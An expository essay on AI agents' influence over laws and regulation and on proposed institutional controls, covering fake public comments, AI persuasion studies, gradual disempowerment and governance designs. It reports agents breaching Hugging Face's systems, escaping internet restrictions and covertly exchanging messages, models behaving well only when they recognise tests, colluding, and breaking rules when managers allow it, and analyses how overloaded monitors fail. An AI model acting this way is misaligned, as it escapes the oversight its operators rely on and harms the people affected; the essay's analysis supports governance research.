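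Using lawsuits to change the law is legitimate, and civil rights groups have done it for decades. It is also more open than secretly breaking a rule, since opponents can argue back and a higher court can reverse the result. But as the legal scholar Marc Galanter described in 1974, frequent litigants can settle the cases they might lose and fight those likely to produce a helpful precedent. A company whose agents handle 1,000 similar disputes could settle 990 and take the ten with the most favourable facts to judgment. A person with a single claim could not use this strategy, and a duty to obey the law would not prevent it, because every step would be lawful.

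## Influence of agents on political decisions about rules

A company that takes only its most favourable cases to judgment influences the law indirectly. It can also try to influence the legislators and officials who write the rules, and agents could do much of that work.

### Formal and actual power

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, distinguish two kinds of political power. Political institutions grant de jure (formal) power, such as a citizen's vote or a monarch's right to issue decrees. De facto (actual) power is what a group can achieve even if the constitution gives it no say, for instance by revolting, paying soldiers or holding protests that disrupt the economy. It depends on the group's wealth and on its members' ability to act together when each would rather leave the effort to others.

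```
political institutions now  → formal power
resources now               → actual power
both kinds of power         → economic rules now, political institutions later
economic rules now          → resources later
```

People who hold power usually preserve the institutions that gave it to them, and a rich group can press for rules that keep it rich. Change often comes from a shock, such as a new technology, that alters who has actual power. In England, Atlantic trade and changes in the land market gradually enriched merchants and landowners until they could challenge the king, which no other group had been strong enough to do. The Civil War of 1642 and the revolution of 1688 then led to limits on the monarch's formal power.

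Acemoglu and his coauthors focus on wealth as a source of actual power because they had no satisfactory theory of the other source, the ability of groups to act together. AI agents could affect both. A better agent can make its owner richer. Agents can also help groups organise by finding the people a proposal affects, drafting their letters and reminding them of the deadline. They can just as easily create the appearance of an organised group where none exists.

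### How wealth could compound through rules

A small invented model shows when this loop would widen a gap. Two sides share all the resources, and one of them holds the share s. In each round,

```
s' = s + k × s(1 − s)(2s − 1) − d × (s − 1/2)
```

Here k is how far the rules favour the richer side, and d is the strength of redistribution. (This k is not the multiplier from the simple feedback model.) Because 2s − 1 is positive only for the side that is ahead, the rules help whichever side is richer. Writing e for the distance from equal shares, s − 1/2, gives

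```
e' = e × (1 + k/2 − d − 2k × e²)
```

When the gap is small, e² hardly matters, so each round multiplies the gap by about 1 + k/2 − d. Equal shares are therefore stable only if d is greater than k/2. (A d above 2 + k/2 would overshoot, but redistribution that strong is unrealistic.)

With k = 0.8, the threshold for d is 0.4. If one side starts with a 55% share, the rules add 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.0198 to it in the first round. Redistribution removes 0.005 if d is 0.1, and 0.025 if d is 0.5.

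| Round | Share with d = 0.1 | Share with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.536 |
| 5 | 0.676 | 0.529 |
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.517 |

With weak redistribution, the richer side's share eventually levels off at about 0.93. Strengthening redistribution by raising d to 0.5 would bring the shares back together, no matter how late the change came.

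But the richer side may also influence d. Suppose redistribution weakens as the gap grows, so that d = 0.5 minus the size of the gap e. The gap still closes if the richer side's share is below 62.5%, but above that tipping point the richer side keeps gaining until it has everything. The numbers are arbitrary, but the comparison shows why it matters whether wealth can buy enough influence to weaken the measures that limit it.

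### Machine-written comments

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. A large number of comments is some evidence that many people cared enough to write, but it is much weaker evidence if software can produce them in seconds.

People were faking public comments in bulk before today's language models existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated over 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, and a college student had used simple software to submit about 7.7 million against it. The Commission repealed the rule, but its chairman had announced his plan before the comments arrived, so they probably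 didn't change the outcome.

A closer vote took place in Southern California in June 2025. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, considered rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 after more than 20,000 comments opposing them, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent 2,490 premature deaths over the coming decades, according to Earthjustice's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*.

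A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) reports that when the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it. CiviClick faces similar allegations in North Carolina. The three denials are evidence that somebody used names without permission, but they don't establish how often this happened. A resident who approved an AI-drafted letter would still have expressed a real opinion.

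It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. The newspaper wrote only that they "may have swayed" the board. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the rules, blames a wider campaign of misinformation by industry, so the board was under other pressure too. Better evidence would be that a member had planned to vote for the rules but changed position because of the comments.

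Legislators may have trouble recognising machine-written letters. In a 2020 field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. The legislators answered 17.3% of the emails written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. Replying to machine-written letters takes time that an office could have spent on actual constituents, though a reply doesn't mean the letter changed anyone's vote.

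### Lobbying tools and machine-drafted rules

Lobbyists have to find relevant bills before they can try to change them. In 2023 John Nay tested whether a language model could decide which bills mattered to a particular company, explain why and draft a letter asking the sponsor for changes. The model judged relevance correctly about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 71% it would have scored by always answering that a bill was irrelevant. Current models would presumably do better. Automating this search matters most to small organisations that can't afford to have someone read every bill, though a large company could use the same tool to follow every legislature in the country.

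Governments use AI to draft rules. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced a plan in 2025 to have AI help write new laws and suggest amendments to existing ones. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations.

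By speeding up drafting, agents could help a regulator respond before a harmful practice spreads and avoid the overcorrection that delay causes. But officials still have to consult the public and defend the rule in court, and both steps could take longer if agents produce more comments and legal claims. If many governments draft with similar models, they may also all end up with the same questionable wording.

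The person who gives the model its instructions still chooses what the rule is for. Porto Alegre's councillors voted on the AI-written text and could have rejected it. They would have less control if they also relied on AI to summarize it, because the agents in the simulated fishery voted very differently on a law depending on the note attached to it.

### Out-persuading experts

Agents can also influence rule-makers indirectly, by changing what voters want. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including elite debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. For the tests of political persuasion, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about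 a non-political topic. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and were paid to prepare.

| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
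| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims, so a dishonest campaign might lose little by inventing evidence.

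The effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign could still exploit the short-term effect by approaching people just before a referendum or the end of a consultation. It would first have to get their attention, though, whereas these participants were paid to take part. The experiment measured people's opinions,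 not their votes or the decisions of any legislature.

If the best systems are expensive, rich campaigns will gain most from them. Cheap access could help small charities and local activists compete. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that supply the models would still have influence, because they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. For example, a company facing a new AI law could block its model from writing campaign material for one side.

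In all these cases, people chose the political goal. A consultant took credit for the Californian campaign, a councillor asked for the ordinance, and researchers assigned the positions that the AI defended. The cases are therefore not evidence that agents lobby on their own initiative. But an agent with a broad instruction such as "increase the shop's profit" might send comments against a new fee without asking its owner. An official would have trouble telling whether the owner had ordered the comments.

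### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment. The argument has five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, choices and cooperation.
2. AI systems become better than human experts in many connected fields. Firms and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't.
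3. People therefore lose influence in each area. They lose wages and business decisions to machines, AI-generated content changes what they value, and officials run an efficient state in which citizens hardly take part.
4. Each loss makes the others worse. Rich automated firms can press for favourable laws, for instance, and a culture that admires efficiency may encourage voters to leave more decisions to AI.
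5. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and by then people no longer have the means to reverse the change.

The political part rests on a claim about why democracy exists. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that liberal democracy is a historical aberration that emerged because states needed free, educated citizens to compete economically and militarily. A state that got its revenue from automated firms and its defence from machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. In the share model, people would lose the ability to keep d high just as k was rising.

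Countries that live off oil offer a rough test, because their governments also depend less on citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies have stayed undemocratic while becoming rich. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. These cases fit the view that political institutions tend to persist, and Norway's suggests that democracy can survive when citizens lose economic leverage. But Norway still depends on its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its experience doesn't show whether democracy would survive if the government no longer needed them.

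### Who would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that ordinary people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If machines do all the work, their income goes to their owners, who by default are people. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Presidents and company directors would keep their formal power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. Davidson thinks it more likely that a few people would hold most of the power. He guesses that a world in which AI systems do what people intend but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

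Defenders of the original argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing actual control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. A shareholder whose company runs entirely on AI might receive dividends for years without being able to change what the company does. Critics answer that kings lost their powers largely through revolts and threats of revolt, so their history hardly supports a prediction of quiet decline.

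The disagreement partly concerns whom the AI would serve. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) thinks that giving everyone a personal AI that faithfully represents them would help a little but not solve the problem, because states and corporations pursue their own goals. A ministry's AI could serve the ministry faithfully and still act against the citizens, or even the minister. Davidson would ask why the minister didn't notice and change the AI's instructions. Much therefore depends on whether people at the top can still understand and redirect the institutions they nominally run.

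Concentration of power would be bad for most citizens, whether or not a few owners escaped it. A strong objection is that citizens who keep the vote could elect a government that taxes AI companies and divides the revenue, as long as elections remain fair and officials carry out the result. Acemoglu and his coauthors note that actual power also affects whether anyone respects a constitution. A group that controls the media, the revenue and the police could leave elections in place but prevent them from changing much.

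Citizens' ability to revolt is a less certain protection. Governments have usually needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, to stop an uprising. Kulveit and his coauthors assume that an AI-enhanced security force would suppress a revolution. If they are right, citizens would have to resist before their government could rely on such a force.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers whose union demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour and welfare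 institutions and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could slow or redirect AI in ways that American institutions would not.

Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in the model, but past resistance often failed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The striking screenwriters had more success, partly because studios still needed scripts and a strike could stop production. According to the disempowerment argument, people will lose this kind of leverage. AI could also create supporters with a stake in its expansion, such as employees of AI companies and of firms that depend on them. Timing matters most, because workers who organise while employers still need them can win legal protections that may outlast their bargaining power.

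### Reactions to the July 2026 breach

Agents can also change rules by alarming people. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach drew attention from politicians, regulators and the public, though the agents weren't trying to influence politics. Several responses followed that year, but the breach didn't cause all of them.

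| Response | Connection with the breach |
|---|---|
| Reports by OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, on 26 August | Direct, since they investigated it |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI, opened in September | Direct, since the inquiry concerns it |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in some training, announced on 18 August | Probably one cause among several |
| OpenAI's wider pause, reported in late September | Later incidents also played a part |
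| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed on 30 September | Began before OpenAI disclosed the breach |
| White House accord, signed on 29 September | Not established |

Axios reported the August pause alongside OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules after the breach. But OpenAI had also warned on 7 August that its next model might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking, which was another reason for caution. OpenAI linked the September pause to an agent that had got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

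The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry shows most clearly why dates matter. According to Axios, it had already started when OpenAI disclosed the breach. It could easily look like a response because Reuters received official confirmation of it two months after the breach. The breach may have widened the inquiry or made it more urgent, but it can't have been the original reason.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed the accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and other incidents had come to light. Without evidence from the negotiations, nobody can separate the effect of the breach from the effects of Amodei's call and the other incidents. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force,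 so by Crawford and Ostrom's test it is closer to a norm than a rule.

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, but within a week Trump rejected new guardrails for AI. The accord that followed relied on the companies to keep their own promises. Public alarm can act as damping feedback, but the companies that caused it may also help decide how strong the response is. Their influence could matter even if Congress later made the accord's terms compulsory, because a company with billions in revenue can afford an outside auditor far more easily than a small competitor can.

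## Designs for keeping rule change under human control

Public alarm usually comes after the harm, so researchers have proposed controls that people could set up beforehand. Some limit how far trouble among agents can spread into the human economy, and some change what an agent gains by breaking a rule. Others restrict who can change the rules, and still others help people see what agents are doing. Most have not been tested outside a simulation, and several have not been tested at all.

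### The boundary between agent and human economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. If agents pay each other from their owners' bank accounts, permeability is high, and a crash in the agents' markets can empty those accounts.

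A separate currency for agents could make the sandbox less permeable. Suppose agents hold 10 million credits, and their owners can convert at most 2% of the total into ordinary money each day. In a panic, no more than 200,000 credits would leave on the first day, which would give supervisors time to act. But the limit would stop some owners from withdrawing money they needed, and some might rush to convert early if they expected a tighter limit, as traders may do before a trading halt. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless, because its agents could do nothing for anyone outside it.

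Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable agent economy to develop by accident, because no single actor controls permeability. Suppose each of ten banks gains 3 units by opening accounts for agents but adds 1 unit to every bank's expected crisis losses, including its own. Opening accounts leaves a bank 2 units better off whatever the others do. But if all ten open accounts, each gains 3 and expects to lose 10. Keeping the boundary is therefore a collective-action problem. A regulator could restrict all the banks in one country, but countries competing for business would face the same choice.

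In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat divides the boundary into six gates: legal recognition, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce inputs such as computing power, and the labour market. Access through each gate could be limited to agents with certain verified properties. For example, an agent that can create and manage other agents might be free to make ordinary payments but need a person to co-sign before it borrows money or buys shares.

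Donnat also describes how a safe arrangement could become dangerous in small steps. A firm removes its trading agent's position limits and lets it trade derivatives, but people still have to sign the contracts. Later, a new law lets automated systems enter binding contracts, and clearing houses start accepting their trades directly. The agent can now take on obligations faster than anyone can check them, although no single change looked alarming. Gatekeepers would have to reassess an agent whenever its powers or the surrounding rules changed, and Donnat acknowledges that agents might misrepresent their own settings. Neither paper tests its proposed design.

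### Enforcement outside the model

Institutional AI is a research programme that puts enforcement outside the agent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out its theory in a companion paper to their experiment on collusion, and give three reasons not to rely on values that training has put into a model:

- A model may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. In one experiment they cite, agents trained on game levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to run to the right. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and kept running.
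- A capable model may override a principle that conflicts with its goal, and may behave well in tests because it recognises them.
- Agents that each behave well alone may still end up colluding when they interact.

In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, training gives an agent norms, while the programme's governance graph adds the "or else", the penalty that turns a norm into a rule. Human institutions also rely on conscience and concern for reputation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents, so they want to rely entirely on formal penalties. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, as it did in their experiment.

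They also argue that institutions are easier to check than agents. Inspecting 1,000 agents for collusion means examining 499,500 pairs as well as each agent, while a governance graph needs checking only once, after which monitoring work grows in proportion to the number of agents. But their proof that a large enough sanction deters cheating covers only agents that cheat alone. If a seller can gain 5 by cheating alone and 12 by cheating with a rival, a sanction of 6 will deter the seller from cheating alone but not with the rival. The designer therefore has to work out what groups could gain, which is some of the work the graph was supposed to avoid.

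The programme's first argument also weakens its case for fines. If nobody knows an agent's goals, nobody can be sure that losing money will deter it. Suspension is more dependable because it removes the agent's access whatever its goals are.

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market experiment, the governance graph reduced severe collusion far more than a written ban did. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports a more mixed result from tests in which agents delegated work. The experimenters made keeping the work in-house increasingly unattractive, but agents could always ask for approval to send it elsewhere. Without any institution, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 0% to 20.8% as the pressure increased. With a written constitution in the agents' instructions, there were no violations in 384 episodes. A software guard with only a local view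 allowed 22 violations, while one that tracked provenance (where things had come from) allowed none. Outside enforcement can therefore do worse than a written instruction if it lacks the information to recognise a violation.

### When few agents would comply unobserved

Critics of this approach can argue that an institution works only if most participants would obey without being watched. Suppose a monitor can investigate 50 violations a week, the fine is 400 and cheating gains 100. If 20 agents cheat, the monitor catches them all, and cheating loses money. If 500 cheat, each has a one-in-ten chance of a fine, so the expected penalty is only 40 and others have a reason to join in. The expected penalty equals the gain when 200 agents cheat, and above that number cheating is profitable on average. The same institution can therefore succeed or fail depending on how many agents try to cheat at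 the start. The monitors may also be agents, which would then need monitoring themselves.

A fine of 800 would raise the tipping point to 400, but it would also make mistakes more costly. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions need institutions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. If a monitor wrongly suspends an agent, the agent needs a way to appeal.

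Experiments indirectly support the critics. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) kept a regulation constant and varied what agents knew about their company and its competitors. Compliance collapsed in most models when a manager authorised a violation or the board put cost savings first. In the most rule-abiding models, strong fines partly offset the manager's influence but barely offset the board's policy. News that another company had been fined improved compliance, while news that one had escaped an audit lowered it by 41 percentage points in one model and 28 in another. Unpunished violations could therefore encourage more violations, as in the example of the overloaded monitor.

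*Interactive Alignment* (2026) examines whether a population of agents can stay aligned with human interests while the agents' preferences mutate and competition selects among them. Alignment eventually collapsed under both types of constitution the paper considered. Neither study directly tests the critics' claim. Researchers could do so by having the same monitor oversee several populations with different shares of agents that obey when unobserved. If the critics are right, training and outside enforcement complement each other, because training would leave fewer violations for the monitor to handle.

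### Who may change the rules

Penalties don't keep people in control if agents can rewrite the rules that impose them. The simplest safeguard is human ratification, where no change takes effect until a person or an elected body approves it. AgentCity requires this approval for changes to its constitution and voting procedure. Reviewers need time and independent information. If agents proposed 200 changes a week and each took half an hour to examine, reviewers would need 100 hours a week. They might start relying on summaries and miss delayed harm, as the agents in the simulated fishery did when their ballot preview showed no immediate victim.

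People could let agents make small adjustments on their own and require human approval only for changes above a threshold. But ten successive increases of 5% raise a limit by 63%, so the threshold would have to apply to the total change as well as to each step.

Fixed constitutional limits prohibit some changes altogether. Germany's constitution, for instance, bars amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity or the country's division into states. Software can apply such a limit exactly, as in the simulated fishery, where agents cannot change the voting procedure. But a mistaken limit is hard to correct. In the common-pot game, the optimiser's constitution kept requiring full contributions even after contributing had begun to lose money. Limits on procedure, such as who may vote, probably stay suitable for longer than limits on quantities, which depend on current conditions.

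A rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it, so its supporters have to defend it again, though this doesn't guarantee a serious review. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 permanent and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. AI agents could also plan around a known date, for example by waiting for a temporary trading restriction to end.

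Staged trials test a rule on part of a market before everyone has to follow it. From October 2016, US regulators raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for about 1,200 smaller companies' shares and left a similar group unchanged for comparison. The gap between buying and selling prices widened in the test group, and the pilot ended on schedule in 2018. Tomašev and colleagues recommend piloting agent economies on limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's electricity or allocating water in a farming district.

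Designers can try a rule on simulated agents even earlier. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) changes only the rule and records how many agents survive and whether the group singles out members for elimination. It also compares the agents with cooperative reference players that occasionally make mistakes:

```
gap = unsafe rate with language-model agents − unsafe rate with reference players
```

If language-model agents reach an unsafe outcome in 30% of runs and the reference players do so in 10%, the gap is 20 percentage points, which means the agents chose badly even though the rule allowed something better. A rule can still be unsafe when the gap is zero, because both rates could be 40%.

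A trial may give misleading results if agents can tell they are in one, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. A small trial could also miss effects that appear only in large groups, such as some of the biases in the naming games.

### Principles for designing institutions

Petter Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* derives seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to AI agents that do scientific research.

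| Principle | Example in science | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews, or collusion between reviewers |
| Accountable authority | Editors' powers depend on their record, and authors can appeal | Conformity, or a permanent elite |
| Separate functions | One decision on whether a result is sound, another on how much attention it deserves | Poor coordination between the two |
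| Independent judgement | Reviewers with different operators and models record their views separately | Shared errors among supposedly different agents |
| Criticism and correction | Journals reward replication and revise the status of published claims | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| Human direction | People set research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose methods | Narrow pursuit of whatever is easy to measure |
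| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare rules in experiments and revise them | Rules that work separately but fail together |

Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that puts five of the principles into practice. It has a machine-readable constitution and a public log of its decisions. The journal illustrates the design but doesn't show that the principles work. To test them, Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents different rules, and measuring what the agents achieve separately from whether they stay within human goals and limits. A population could be productive and still stray from those goals and limits. The experiment could show whether agents follow the goals they receive, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

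### Aligning institutions and AI together

Human direction of AI systems is of limited use if the people giving directions work for an institution with harmful goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) therefore proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. The "stack" is the series of layers between a person and the wider economy. For example, a user's wish for meaningful friendships reaches a recommendation system as clicks and viewing time, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. An AI system can serve the company perfectly without helping the user form those friendships.

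Edelman and colleagues give three reasons why institutions lose touch with values. Incentives at one level distort information about values at another, as in the friendship example. Shared goals can be hard to express, so a debate about schools may focus on test scores even if parents also want creative children. And democratic feedback takes years, while technology changes much faster.

One proposed remedy is "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to the person's other values and to shared norms. A list of preferences may show only that somebody chose another hour of videos. A thick model is meant to show whether the choice reflected friendship, habit or compulsion. Knowing the reason behind a rule could also help officials apply it to new situations.

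Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Somebody has to decide what counts as a value and what counts as a compulsion, and if a platform decides, it could dismiss users' complaints as passing impulses. An agent allowed to apply the purpose of a rule instead of its wording could also change the rule in practice without any vote.

### Identifying agents and recording what they do

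Every control needs a way to tell which agent did what. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents digital identifiers and credentials that are hard to forge. For example, a marketplace could sign a certificate stating that a selling agent had completed 500 orders, and a buyer that trusted the marketplace could check the signature. Regulators could revoke credentials, and the law could forbid dealing with unregistered agents.

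Some identifiers are disposable, so agents can still restart under another name. Buyers could protect themselves by distrusting agents without a history, but this would hurt honest newcomers. Proof of personhood, which verifies that each account belongs to a different person, could stop one owner from claiming a thousand people's share of a benefit. One such system scans people's irises, which many might refuse.

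Incident records help investigators reconstruct what happened, but there can be too many for people to read. Törnberg recounts that in the July 2026 tests, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one a minute, a person would need nearly 1,200 hours to read them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose several layers of oversight. AI overseers would look for suspicious activity, automated adjudicators could freeze an account while they gathered evidence, and people would decide the most serious or unusual cases.

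Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, warn that adding ever more automated controllers can exclude people. They want people to lead audits, and to define and record each agent's objectives so that responsibility can be traced. The two approaches could work together if human auditors also checked a random sample of the cases that the automated layers dismissed. Otherwise, people would see only the cases the software flagged.

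The available controls also depend on who runs the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tiers.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One insurer's claims-processing agents | The insurer can control the whole system |
| Federated governance | Several firms' agents on a shared marketplace | Each firm controls its own agents, and shared rules cover the rest |
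| Open environment | Agents that meet on the public internet | No central authority, so control depends on public infrastructure and collective action |

A company can require human approval before its own agents act, but it cannot require this of a stranger's agent. In an open environment, it could tightly limit what its own agent may do. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify the tier before deciding whether to deploy an agent. They note that other controls depend on filling certain gaps, including standards for agent identity, but they make no policy recommendations.

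### Technical protocols with little governance

Ruan looked for working institutions around OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's agents. He drew up 64 yes-or-no indicators based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons' theory of what a society needs to last. They covered functions such as allocating resources, making collective decisions, settling disputes and passing on values. Public evidence supported at most 19% of the indicators (about 12), though the figure ranged from 17% to 30% under different assumptions. None of the 12 pathways that should connect the main institutions was working.

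The agents had technical infrastructure, including a public registry of add-ons called skills. But an attack had put 1,184 malicious skills into circulation, and more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet. Ruan also found technical infrastructure without matching governance in the wider protocols that let agents communicate, use tools and pay each other. Dozens of independent teams had built these protocols, so the lack of governance is probably not limited to OpenClaw.

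The 19% figure depends heavily on the checklist. Parsons' framework includes kinship and socialisation, which a market of software agents may not need. The score also relies on public evidence, which could miss private controls. The low score is therefore better evidence that nobody has built these institutions than that agents need all of them.

### Whose interests the rules serve

Ruan sees the simplicity of today's agent societies as an opportunity, because institutions are easier to design before habits are established. Donnat likewise warns that early choices become hard to reverse once companies build products around them. But acting early gives more influence to the companies already present. Certification fees, like the cost of an outside auditor, would also be hardest for small competitors to afford.

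The European Union's data protection regulation offers a precedent. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that shortly after it took effect in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

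Rules can also favour people with better agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctioning shared resources and giving every user the same amount of agent currency, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result is fair, in Dworkin's sense, if nobody would prefer another person's bundle of resources and leftover currency. Equal budgets would prevent rich users from winning just by spending more, but a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully, and people without agents could not bid. If only 400 of a town's 1,000 residents had agents, an auction of charging times for electric cars would reflect only those 400 people's wishes. The town could reserve some times for the others or give them a public agent, but it would first have to ask what they wanted.

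A human veto alone doesn't solve this problem, because the human might be the marketplace's owner. Törnberg argues that those who direct agents must themselves be accountable to the people affected. A marketplace could, for example, give customers and small sellers a vote on major rule changes, whether or not they use agents. Early rules could also carry expiry dates so that companies that arrived later would have a say in renewing them, although established companies would probably have more money to spend on campaigning.
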